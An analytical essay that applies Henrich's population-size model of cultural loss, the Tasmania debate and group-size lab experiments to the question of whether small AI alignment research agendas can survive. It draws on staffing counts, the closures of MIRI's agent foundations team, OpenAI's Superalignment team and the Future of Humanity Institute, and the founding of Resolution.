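Nobody knows α or β for research. Henrich hoped archaeologists would estimate them for different tools by having people learn to make the tools. For agent foundations, one would have to measure how much worse a typical student is than the best living researcher at choosing a definition or spotting a flawed argument, and there is no accepted scale for either skill.

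### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich's main example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. It had about 4,000 inhabitants when Europeans arrived. Henrich estimates that 800 to 1,000 of them learned any one skill from each other, leaving out children and assuming that men and women learned different crafts.

By his account the Tasmanians then had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Much of the difference seems to have come from the Tasmanians losing tools they once had. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear from the record at about the same time. But stone tools became slightly better,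 as one would expect if they were simple enough for a small population to keep improving.

Henrich argues against others' suggestion that the Tasmanians gave up fishing, bone tools and warm clothing because these weren't worth the trouble in their climate. He compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, a colder place at the tip of South America. People there fished with nets and spears and made bone-tipped arrows in a fourteen-step process that used seven tools. They outnumbered the Tasmanians at least two to one and had regular contact with larger groups to the north.

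Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and its use of the Tasmanian evidence. They argue that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. A bone point is easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. After giving them up, Tasmanians still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. If a shrinking pool of learners had caused the loss, the harder skills should have gone first.

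Critics object that the model depends on everybody copying the most skilled person. In simulations where people copied whatever was most common, or learned only from a parent, population size had no effect on skill. When people copied somebody at random, population size mattered only within a certain range. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents, at least at first. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2019) adds that the model works as claimed only if some people are implausibly skilled.

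Henrich had considered a version in which people learn partly from the most skilled person and partly from their parents, which slows the change in skill without moving the threshold. But he assumes that what people learn from their parents neither improves nor deteriorates on average. As the share of learning from parents approaches 100 percent, the effect of population size fades, so Henrich and his critics disagree mainly about how people learn.

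Vaesen and colleagues also collected eight field studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Two found that larger populations had more complex tools. The other six did not, and most of them found that complexity was associated with environmental risk instead. Derex and Mesoudi (2020), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, defend the model against these results. They point out that some of the studies share data and so aren't independent, and that most measure the size of a group but not how many outsiders it was in contact with, which is what matters in Henrich's theory. They also stress that population size sets an upper limit on complexity, so a large population with no use for complex tools won't make any.

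The defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a simple toolkit in a large population no longer counts against it. Tasmania seems to be weak evidence either way, because bone tools there declined over several thousand years and the cause is still unresolved.

The argument about who learns from whom carries over to research more directly. A doctoral student usually learns mainly from one supervisor, which is closer to learning from a parent than to copying the best person in the field. If six students each learn only from their own mentor, having five other mentors around does little to stop their skills from fading. The benefit Henrich describes depends on students recognizing who is best at something and spending time with that person. Researchers at different institutions can arrange this through visits and joint supervision, which may be unnecessary when everyone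 works at the same institution.

The model also leaves out practice. Vaesen and colleagues point out that a group can make up for losing its most gifted members by spending more time learning. Researchers can do the same if someone funds the extra years.

### Group size in the laboratory

Several teams have tried to test the effect of group size directly by giving volunteers something to make and varying how many people they could learn from. In one of the best-known experiments, published in 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students earned points, and eventually money, for building virtual arrowheads or fishing nets. Nets earned more but were harder to build. The players first watched a demonstration of both tasks. After each attempt, they could see the scores of the others in their group and study one person's method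 step by step.

According to Derex and Mesoudi, larger groups' tools were less likely to deteriorate and more likely to improve, and larger groups were more likely to keep making both arrowheads and nets. *Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. In response, *Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimated that a person playing alone would have an 80 percent chance of making only arrowheads by the end. If group members behaved independently, a group of *n* would abandon nets with probability 0.8^*n*.

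| Group size | Groups | Groups that had abandoned nets by the end | Number expected from 0.8^*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 |

The match is good, although Derex and colleagues had to estimate the 80 percent from the same players, all of whom had been in groups. It suggests that larger groups kept the harder skill because only one member had to succeed, which is also why eight lines of mentors outlast one. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that larger groups protect a skill from disappearing. It is poor evidence that they make anyone better at it, because individual players in larger groups were only somewhat more likely to build nets, and the difference could easily have been chance.

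Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2013), in *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, arranged volunteers in successive generations, each of which learned from the one before. Some learners could study the work of one predecessor and others that of five. In the first experiment, the task was to reproduce a picture with image-editing software. Over ten generations, performance improved steadily among those with five predecessors but not among those with one. In the second experiment, the first generation was trained to tie a difficult set of knots, so later generations could only keep or lose the skill. It declined faster among those with one predecessor. By the last generation of both experiments, everyone with five predecessors did better than everyone with one.

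Of these, the knot experiment is closest to a minority agenda that already has experts and is trying not to lose what they know. Having five demonstrators seems to have helped mainly by letting learners choose whom to watch. When learners could decide how to spend their time, they overwhelmingly chose to watch a single demonstrator, as Henrich's model assumes.

Experiments with paper planes gave a different result. Caldwell and Millen (2010), in *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory*, asked volunteers to build planes that would fly as far as possible, and found no advantage in seeing more people's work. People in the larger groups had less time to look at each plane, which might have hidden a benefit. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, therefore gave everybody the same ninety seconds per plane. They divided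 543 students among chains of eight generations in which each person saw one, two or four planes from the previous generation, along with the distance each had flown. Other students worked alone and built eight planes in a row.

Between the first and eighth generations, flights became 1.21 metres longer in the chains where people saw one plane. Flights became 0.22 metres longer where people saw two planes and 0.23 metres shorter where they saw four, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. The larger groups had better designs to copy, since the best of four first attempts usually flew further than a single one, but their members copied less accurately. Fay and colleagues suggest that four designs were too many to hold in mind at once.

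Derex and Mesoudi object that this was not a test of Henrich's model, because participants had to look at every plane, including the bad ones, while people in the model pick out the best example and ignore the rest. That is a fair point about the model, but a newcomer to a research agenda may be more like Fay's students. Nobody gives newcomers a ranking of the field's papers, though a good mentor helps partly by telling them what to skip. Reading four incompatible accounts of what an agent is could well leave them more confused than reading one.

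In 2020, Derex and Mesoudi counted five experiments from four research groups that had found that larger groups do better, while the two sets of paper-plane experiments had not. The supporting experiments used very different tasks, which makes the general effect more believable. But some of them let people combine ideas from several other people, which is not part of Henrich's model, so a larger group may help for more than one reason.

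How people are connected also affects the result. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) used a computer game with human players and automated learners, and found that partly connected groups did better than fully connected ones. People who can all see each other's work tend to settle on the same solution and stop exploring others. Derex and Mesoudi warn that sparse connections also make it easier to lose a skill, and suspect that skills that are hard to learn need dense networks. An agenda that depends on tacit knowledge may need to keep its people close together to pass that knowledge on, even though spreading them among institutions would bring in more ideas and protect the agenda if an institution closed. Regular long visits are a possible compromise.

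### Why these results transfer poorly to research

The experimental groups had one to sixteen members, about as many as the smallest alignment agendas, so they are a closer match in size than Tasmania. In most other respects, the experiments are very unlike research. *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* urges caution about applying any simplified laboratory simulation to the real world.

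Volunteers in these studies learn a task in an hour or less. Fay's students had five minutes to fold a plane, and people who worked alone improved as much as the chains that saw one plane at a time, so the task didn't require knowledge from earlier generations. In research, a student may spend several years learning what earlier people knew before adding anything. The loss at each step could therefore be much larger, and maintaining a theory might take a larger group than maintaining the skill of tying a knot.

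Every task also came with a score, so players could find the best example without understanding why it was good. A plane's flight, for instance, takes seconds to measure. Singular learning theory has a comparable test where it predicts how a real network behaves. Agent foundations mostly lacks one, so a student who copies the most confident person there could be copying the wrong one. In Henrich's model, larger groups have less of an advantage if people can't tell who is best, and they may have none if people copy at random.

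Laboratory groups also never run out of recruits, because the experimenter replaces each generation on schedule and nobody leaves for a better salary or loses a grant. The studies measure whether skill declines while the number of people stays fixed, so they provide no information about *m*, the rate of departures or the chance that an employer closes, which determine whether an agenda has anyone left in it.

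Researchers also have papers, code and recorded talks, which preserve knowledge when no expert is available, so a real agenda should be more durable than a chain of people copying knots. But the deep learning laboratories of the 1990s also published papers, and other laboratories could not reproduce their results from them. A more useful experiment would give capable outsiders the complete written record of a small agenda, without access to the researchers behind it, and measure how many months they take to extend a result or find a known error. Comparing them with a second team that can consult one mentor would show how much of the agenda is missing from the written record.

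## How many people work on each alignment agenda today

The calculations in the previous section start from a number of people, which for alignment agendas is a rough guess. About 600 FTEs worked on technical AI safety in 2025, across about 70 overlapping agendas. More than a quarter of the agendas with an FTE estimate had ten or fewer, and one of the smallest seems to consist mainly of one researcher. Several of these agendas changed considerably in 2026, when a new organization hired many of their people.

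### Counting by organization, by agenda and by job

The simplest way to count is to list every organization that works on AI safety, estimate how many safety staff each has, and add them up. In September 2025 this gave about 600 full-time equivalents for technical research, at roughly 70 organizations, and about 500 for non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. In 2022 the same method gave 300 for technical research and 100 for non-technical work.

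The estimates for single organizations come mostly from their websites, and some are poor. The list had 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. Another organization is listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The method also misses university researchers who work on safety but don't belong to a self-described safety organization.

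Arb Research estimated the FTEs on each agenda separately. The low ends of its ranges add up to about 1,100 and the high ends to about 2,900, excluding the more than 500 people who adjust models by optimizing their outputs. These totals exceed 600 partly because some people are counted under more than one agenda, and probably also because the list of organizations leaves out some university and company researchers.

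The closest thing to a count from 2026 covers only four companies. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) reports that Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3 percent of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. The column also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

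Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, while the 2025 list of organizations had 40. Anthropic may have hired more people in between, but the definitions also differ. Glass.ai included people working on security and on protecting users' mental health, temporary fellows, and participants in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said the estimates were too low but declined to provide their own. Glass.ai didn't break its figures down by agenda, so they don't show whether a company employs anyone on a particular theory.

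Shallow Review estimates that the field grows by around 20 percent a year, close to the rate in the list of organizations. If that rate held, technical AI safety would reach about 750 FTEs by late 2026. The smallest agendas can shrink even while the rest of the field grows.

### The smallest agendas

Eighteen agendas have at most ten FTEs on Arb Research's estimates, including every theoretical agenda that has an estimate. Several of them need a short explanation:

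- The learning-theoretic agenda, led by Vanessa Kosoy, aims at a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI systems.
- Heuristic explanations are formal accounts of why a neural network behaves as it does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use them to predict rare, dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing would miss.
- Research on natural abstractions asks how minds form concepts and when one mind's concepts can be translated into another's.
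- Tiling agents is the part of agent foundations that deals with systems that modify themselves.
- Work on asymptotic guarantees tries to prove that a training process becomes safe if it has enough data, time and computing power.
- Brain-like AGI safety is Steven Byrnes's study of the brain circuits behind human social instincts, which might be adapted for AGI, or artificial general intelligence.

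The table adds agent foundations, for which Arb Research gives no estimate, and singular learning theory, which is larger.

| Agenda | FTEs in 2025 | Employers | Funders in 2025 | Training newcomers? | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1–5 | One researcher named | Astera Institute | Unknown | Byrnes had published plans for the year |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | Mainly CORAL, a small nonprofit | Four, two of them British government bodies | Unknown | CORAL still active in June |
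| Tiling agents | 1–10 | One researcher named | None listed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Heuristic explanations | 1–10 | Mainly ARC | None listed | Unknown | ARC was expanding |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | Unclear; five researchers named | None listed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Asymptotic guarantees | 5–10 | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | AISI | Unknown | Several researchers moved to Resolution |
| Agent foundations | No estimate; eight researchers named | Dovetail, Google DeepMind and others | None listed | Yes, through a Dovetail fellowship | A team joined Resolution |
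| Singular learning theory | 10–50, including related work | Mainly Timaeus | Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds | Some, on the job | Timaeus researchers moved to Resolution |

An empty funding entry doesn't mean an agenda has no money, since somebody must be paying most of these people. The column on newcomers is even less reliable. For example, two people outside the learning-theoretic agenda's core three wrote papers for it in 2025, but those papers don't show whether either person is learning to lead the work.

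The evidence for singular learning theory is slightly better. In spring 2026 Timaeus advertised for three research scientists and an engineer, and said applicants didn't need to know the theory in depth, so it must have expected to teach new hires.

The biggest change of 2026 was the founding of Resolution, a nonprofit that brings together researchers from Timaeus and AISI's Alignment Team. When it launched in June, it aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years. It later received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of this, $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs.

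Those 40 to 80 people won't all work on one agenda. Resolution named five broad areas of interest, including learning theory, game theory and ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. An even split would give each area 8 to 16 people, some of them engineers. Resolution has since added an agent foundations team, which joined partly to see whether AI could speed up its research, according to *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*.

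The move gives singular learning theory more money from fewer funders. The agenda had three listed funders in 2025, whereas Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder. Resolution also doesn't plan to hire early-career researchers who need substantial mentoring, and its founders acknowledge that recruiting experienced researchers may leave fewer opportunities for those who need it.

### Almost nobody, or a few hundred?

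The day after Resolution's launch, two safety researchers posted *PSA* on LessWrong, arguing that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. Their list of those who do included ARC, probably Resolution, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered people at universities or working independently, and it ended with two question marks. They regarded most other safety research as indirect, including tests of dangerous abilities, policy work, and attempts to get useful work safely from AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

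One commenter replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. This count included people who develop better ways to supervise AI systems, investigate how honesty or cheating carries over to new situations, study the inner workings of neural networks, or try to provoke bad behaviour.

Arb Research's ranges can support either answer. Its theoretical agendas add up to between 14 and 73 FTEs, about the size of community the post describes. The two largest lines of interpretability research, together with work on how narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour and work on deliberately attacking models, add up to at least 260 FTEs. Both totals are before removing duplicates. The two sides could agree on what every researcher does and still reach different totals because they count different agendas.

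Omissions from the post explain much less. Commenters objected that it had left out CORAL, Geodesic, Softmax and AE Studio, among others. These four had about two dozen FTEs in total, according to the 2025 estimates. Commenters also mentioned teams inside AI companies, but the main dispute is over whether those teams count.

The disagreement is about whether work on today's models will carry over to much more capable ones. One commenter, guessing at the reasoning behind the post, suggested that people who work on current systems drift towards methods that work only because the systems are weak. The commenter who counted a few hundred people expects incremental methods to help align slightly superhuman systems, and thinks it's a stretch to say such work isn't alignment. Another pointed out that the post didn't apply its own standard consistently, since it counted some of DeepMind's work on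 debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge, although debate isn't designed to work at every level of capability.

The two researchers later called their original title unnecessarily provocative and said they weren't confident about where to draw the line. They had wanted to correct the belief that a large fraction of the safety community works directly on aligning superintelligence, and the larger count is consistent with their point.

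A minority agenda's survival depends partly on how many other researchers could take up its work, which neither total measures. Singular learning theory could recruit from a few hundred people who study current models, because it uses some of the same skills and experiments. Most of them would have to learn a very different subject before they could take over the learning-theoretic agenda.

### How the counts go wrong

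Agendas at opposite ends of the range of 1 to 10 FTEs face very different risks of losing all their researchers. If each researcher has a one-in-ten chance of leaving each year, as in the earlier examples, an agenda with one person has a 41 percent chance of having nobody left after five years. With ten people who leave independently of one another, the chance is about 0.01 percent.

FTEs are also the wrong unit for measuring how easily an agenda's knowledge could be lost. Ten people who each spend a tenth of their time on an agenda count as one FTE, the same as one full-time researcher. The ten may make slower progress, but their knowledge is much harder to lose. FTE counts also don't distinguish mentors from other staff.

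Lists of names go out of date quickly. Arb Research lists Mrinank Sharma first under safeguards (the filters and monitors that block harmful outputs), but he left Anthropic in February 2026, according to Mint. It lists Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau as AISI researchers under asymptotic guarantees, but both have since helped to found Resolution. Moves like theirs don't necessarily shrink an agenda, but they can raise or lower the number of organizations that employ its researchers.

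Private work, by contrast, leads to undercounts. Arb Research used only public information and mostly captured work that was far enough along to write a paper about. A company could have three people on a theoretical agenda without anyone outside knowing, and if that agenda was counted at three FTEs, its true size would be double. However, these people can't keep the agenda alive for outsiders if their employer never lets them publish or teach.

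The size of an agenda also depends on where you draw its boundary. Abram Demski appears under both agent foundations and tiling agents, and Sam Eisenstat under both agent foundations and natural abstractions. Merging these three agendas with the learning-theoretic agenda would give one agenda with 15 named researchers, which would look much more likely to survive than four small ones.

Merging them is reasonable if these people can do and judge each other's work. Demski, quoted by Arb Research, says that research partnerships slowly drifted apart over a decade, but that in spring 2025 a circle of colleagues seemed to have "arrived at a shared space". This is one participant's impression, but if it is right, parts of agent foundations were becoming a single community while other people were counting them separately.

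The range of 10 to 50 FTEs makes singular learning theory look too large, because it covers all research on how structure develops during training, and some of the papers listed there don't use the theory. Timaeus had about eight FTEs in 2025. Some of its researchers are also listed under data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples, so they may be counted twice.

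A commenter from AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment, found that the review listed three of the company's papers under made-up titles and included a critique that didn't exist. The commenter suspected that an AI system had invented them. Arb Research replied that people had written the whole review, using language models for some tasks, and has since corrected the titles. The team had also asked 50 researchers to check entries in their own areas, so such mistakes may be less common elsewhere in the review, but nobody has audited the headcounts.

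### Which agendas look too small

Brain-like AGI safety is the clearest case of an agenda that depends on one person. It has one named researcher (Steven Byrnes), one funder and an estimated five FTEs at most. Other people wrote some of the papers in its entry, but none of them is obviously ready to take over. Even if the agenda had ten FTEs, twice the top estimate, few people would probably be able to judge the work as a whole without Byrnes. Neuroscientists already have some of the relevant skills, so the agenda might be easier to restart than one with its own mathematics.

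The learning-theoretic agenda looks almost as fragile. If each of its three people had the same one-in-ten chance of leaving each year and nobody replaced them, it would have a 7 percent chance of losing all three within five years and a 50 percent chance within fifteen. Its four funders protect it from the loss of any one grant, but not from CORAL closing. Its small size is fairly certain, because Arb Research gives a single number and the 2025 list of organizations puts CORAL at two FTEs.

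Heuristic explanations had only about four FTEs at ARC in 2025, but the agenda seems less isolated. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson co-wrote a paper on one of its conjectures, and other theorists could work on such problems without adopting the whole agenda. They could continue some of the mathematics if ARC closed, though ARC's judgment about which results matter for alignment might be lost.

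Tiling agents and natural abstractions are harder to assess. Each may be too small to survive alone, but they share researchers with agent foundations, and nobody has published a reliable count of that larger group. Someone could find out fairly easily by asking the 15 named researchers in the four overlapping agendas how much time they spend on the work, who pays them, who else could lead it and whom they are training.

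## Alignment agendas that depended on one organization

Several of the smallest alignment agendas rely mainly on one employer. Three employers ended such teams within three months in 2024. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in April, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) parted with its agent foundations team at the end of June. As far as is known, none of these teams ended because a funder withdrew. Three researchers from MIRI's former team joined Resolution in 2026.

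### MIRI's agent foundations team

MIRI made agent foundations its main work in 2013. *Our Team*, MIRI's undated and possibly incomplete staff page, lists five people who worked on agent foundations questions: Benya Fallenstein, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski.

MIRI changed direction often. It began in 2000 with the aim of building smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and turned to alignment in about 2003. From 2006 it concentrated on building a community of people concerned about the risks of such AI. It then worked on agent foundations, before moving to more engineering-heavy alignment research in 2017 and to policy and public communication in 2023. MIRI (2024) recounts this history in its *Mission and Strategy Update* and defends the changes on the grounds that it should drop any strategy that turns out to be wrong. That is a sensible rule for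 an organization, but it led to five changes in 23 years, and an agenda that may need decades is unlikely to survive many such changes.

The agent foundations team survived the 2017 change and had years of warning before it ended. In December 2020, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, wrote that the engineering-heavy research had largely failed. Over the next two years, the agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

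Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within the organization. As AI advanced, they came to doubt that such work could produce significant results in time. According to its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI considered changing the team's focus, or making it an independent group that would use MIRI's charitable status but raise its own money. Its senior leaders decided instead to separate from the team completely.

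MIRI had enough money to fund a small research team. It expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, after spending about $5.6 million that year (MIRI, 2024). Five researchers at $200,000 each (a guess at the full cost) would have cost less than a fifth of what it spent.

Some people who shared MIRI's general outlook disagreed with the decision or its reasoning. Lisa Thiergart, its research manager, had argued in a note to the strategy update that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. A commenter on the update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. Slow progress by so few people is weak evidence that the problem can't be solved in time. Another commenter, replying to the newsletter, pointed out that the pause in AI development MIRI now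 campaigned for would help only if somebody did research during it. A MIRI employee answered that the organization still sponsored some alignment research, and said that they personally thought it was good that agent foundations existed.

The team then looked for a new institution to host it. One volunteer who helped had first drafted an open letter against the separation, but came to think the researchers would be better off at an institution that believed in their work. But the researchers hadn't agreed on a leader or a common agenda. A new organization, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), applied for money on behalf of several of them and received relatively little, according to a later comment under MIRI's newsletter. They mostly ended up applying for grants individually.

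Demski (2024) described his search for funding in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, when he had been out of work for a little over a month. Discussions about the team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and grant and job applications took up more after that. Because of the separation, the agenda lost months of work even from somebody who never left it. Demski opened an account on Patreon, a website where supporters pay monthly, and went back to research on tiling agents without a grant.

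Demski also wanted to work more openly. MIRI had kept some of its research secret, and Demski thought this had slowed MIRI down by cutting off feedback. He planned to write more in public and let anyone listen to some of his research calls. Secrecy is especially risky for an agenda that depends on one organization, because outsiders can't continue work they have never seen.

By 2025 funding had improved, though much of it came from one person. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists grants that a panel advised the technology investor Jaan Tallinn to make. They included $593,000 for a research programme led by Eisenstat and $244,000 for two AFFINE projects. The panel also recommended $258,000 for John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, and $140,000 for CORAL, which works on the learning-theoretic agenda. These researchers no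 longer shared an employer, but they could still have lost much of their income at the same time if Tallinn had stopped giving.

MIRI was one of two charities that were to receive Eisenstat's grant on his behalf. Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were among the twelve evaluators, but the announcement doesn't show how each of them rated the work. MIRI's leaders had stopped paying for the agenda but were evidently willing to help it get money elsewhere.

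By early September 2026, Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant were colleagues again, having joined Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni on a team at Resolution that intends to continue agent foundations in the spirit of the old group. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists three current subjects: how minds form concepts, when one agent can trust another, and better foundations for game theory. The AFFINE seminar, held for a month in the Czech Republic in 2026, had thirty participants, and its mentors included Demski, Hänni and CORAL's Vanessa Kosoy. Its organizers had little financial security, and about a month later AFFINE requested enough money to pay them the minimum wage for two months.

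The agenda continued through two years when the people working on it had no common employer. Three of the five people on the old staff list are in the new team, but the list is undated and some of the five may have left before 2024, so this isn't a retention rate. It is also impossible to know how many students would have joined if there had been a team.

### OpenAI's alignment teams

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Its two leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and the company then disbanded the team, less than a year after creating it. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

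The best available head count covers a wider group. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that the company had had about 30 people working on the safety of future human-level or stronger AI, and that about 16 remained by August (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He said nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "sort of individually giving up". OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

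These departures test an assumption behind some of the earlier calculations, that each researcher has a one-in-ten chance of leaving in a year, independently of the others. Under that assumption, the chance of losing 14 or more of 30 people in a year is less than one in three million, and doubling the rate raises it only to about one in a thousand. But people who decide separately can still leave together, because they are reacting to the same employer. A large team under one management therefore protects an agenda much less than its size suggests.

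After OpenAI lost its Superalignment team, it let some of the remaining researchers move to other teams and continue similar projects. Leike went to Anthropic and continued part of the work there. Research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors was still under way in 2026 at several places, including Google DeepMind and Resolution. The agenda had never depended on one organization, so losing one team did far less damage than it would have done to agent foundations in 2020.

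OpenAI has a poor record of keeping alignment teams. A similar group had left in 2020 over concerns about the company's commitment to alignment, according to MIRI's newsletter. OpenAI also dissolved its mission alignment team in 2026. An AI company has the money and the models that alignment researchers need, but it also has products to sell, and it can reassign a team without giving up any public commitment to safety.

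### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The institute hosted many small agendas and never had one central problem. Its researchers helped start work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), AI alignment, AI governance and several other subjects.

The Future of Humanity Institute had several funders, including Elon Musk, the European Research Council and the Future of Life Institute. But it belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which stopped it from raising money or hiring from 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The institute blamed growing administrative obstacles, according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*.

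A hiring freeze hurts an institute's ability to replace its researchers long before it stops their work. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and nobody replaces them, about a third are gone after four years, and the rest are four years older. The institute can still publish good work, but it can't hire promising students, and students who notice will go elsewhere.

Much of the work had moved to other organizations by the time the institute closed or soon afterward. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the institute and became independent in 2021, and $60,000 for the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, where Bostrom now works. Stuart Armstrong, another former member, co-founded the company Aligned AI. The governance work did best because its researchers had already built an organization that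 could hire and raise money on its own. The institute's broader mixture of philosophy and speculation about the future had no successor of comparable size.

### Sparse autoencoders, an agenda with several homes

A language model represents ideas as patterns of activity across many of its units, and one unit may take part in many unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained to separate these patterns. It rewrites the model's activity as a combination of a few components from a very large set, and researchers hope each component will match a recognizable concept. Many interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, adopted the method in 2023 and 2024.

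In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team had found that a much simpler detector, trained directly on the model's activity, detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did. The researchers kept their jobs and changed methods. Arb Research lists *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a later statement of their new direction, among DeepMind's outputs for the year.

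As with MIRI's decision, the leaders of an important group lost confidence in a line of research. But Anthropic and university groups kept using sparse autoencoders and related methods, and students could still find supervisors. The DeepMind team's doubts remained a scientific opinion that people elsewhere could test and, if it was wrong, disprove.

Comparing agent foundations with sparse autoencoders isn't quite fair to agent foundations. Sparse autoencoders are a technique that anyone who can train neural networks can learn from public code, so the method needs few specialists to survive. DeepMind also had an experimental result to go on, whereas MIRI's leaders had to judge whether the theory would be ready in time, which no experiment could settle.

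### The argument for Resolution

Resolution combines small organizations in an attempt to solve their problems. Researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it as Sequent in June 2026, but renamed it two weeks later because a startup was already using that name. The founding team of seven included Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in mathematics to work on singular learning theory.

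The founders offer three main reasons for having one large organization. The first is that researchers can interact more often. In its launch announcement, Resolution gives the example of its two founding groups. Singular learning theory might show when during training an intervention would most affect a model, but not what behaviour to aim for. Research on supervising advanced AI addresses what to aim for, but needs a theory of which habits a model is likely to learn. If separate organizations share such ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have exchanged ideas only about six times.

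Another reason is security, since AI companies may not give outsiders their most advanced models unless the outsiders can protect them from theft, and one security system can serve many research teams. The founders also expected to raise money more easily together. They aimed for $100–150 million at first and hoped to raise at least ten times as much later, largely to pay for computing to automate research.

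The funding argument has already proved right. Coefficient Giving confirmed its $160 million grant to Resolution six weeks after the first conversation, and $108 million of that is certain. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $276,000 for Timaeus, three-quarters of it conditional on matching donations. The whole round came to about $34 million for more than 80 organizations and projects.

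The case for interaction is plausible but less certain. Resolution's example is of two groups that had already worked together while at different employers. Daily contact should help people pass on tacit knowledge, but in the experiments described earlier, people who could all see each other's work tended to settle on the same solution. The founders similarly believe that safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and they accept that the same pressure could affect their own organization.

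To resist it, they chose a federated structure. A handful of research directors will each lead an area, with substantial freedom to set its direction, shape its culture and hire its staff. All report to Irving.

### Does the federated structure protect an agenda?

The structure should work well when one research director loses confidence in an agenda. A director of learning theory who gives up on singular learning theory, for example, has no authority over agent foundations. The organization also exists to pursue several approaches that its founders say could all fail, so doubts about one are no reason to abandon the rest. At MIRI, by contrast, agent foundations lost its main support when two people came to doubt it.

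Losing a director is a bigger danger. Resolution says its final set of areas will depend on which directors join, which suggests that an area could end if its director leaves. The agent foundations team has some protection, because three of its five members have worked on these questions for many years and one of them could probably take over. An area built around one eminent recruit and several new hires would lack that protection.

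Irving's position is harder to guard against. Every director reports to him, and neither of Resolution's two main announcements describes anything that would stop him, or a successor with different views, from closing an area. Members of the agent foundations team have said publicly that they expect to disagree with some of the organization's priorities, and that joining doesn't mean they endorse its other work. This openness is healthy, and Resolution plans to publish some of the discussions, but in a serious dispute over money the team would still be arguing with its employer.

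A board can protect an agenda from its own leader. The head of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, became convinced that nobody can tell whether such efforts do more good than harm. Other researchers on its conceptual team reached similar views. The board and the rest of the staff still supported the existing priorities, so the head stepped down and two successors took over, whereas at MIRI it was the researchers who left while the doubters stayed. A board can also close everything at once, even in an organization with federated divisions, because all the divisions belong to the same legal body.

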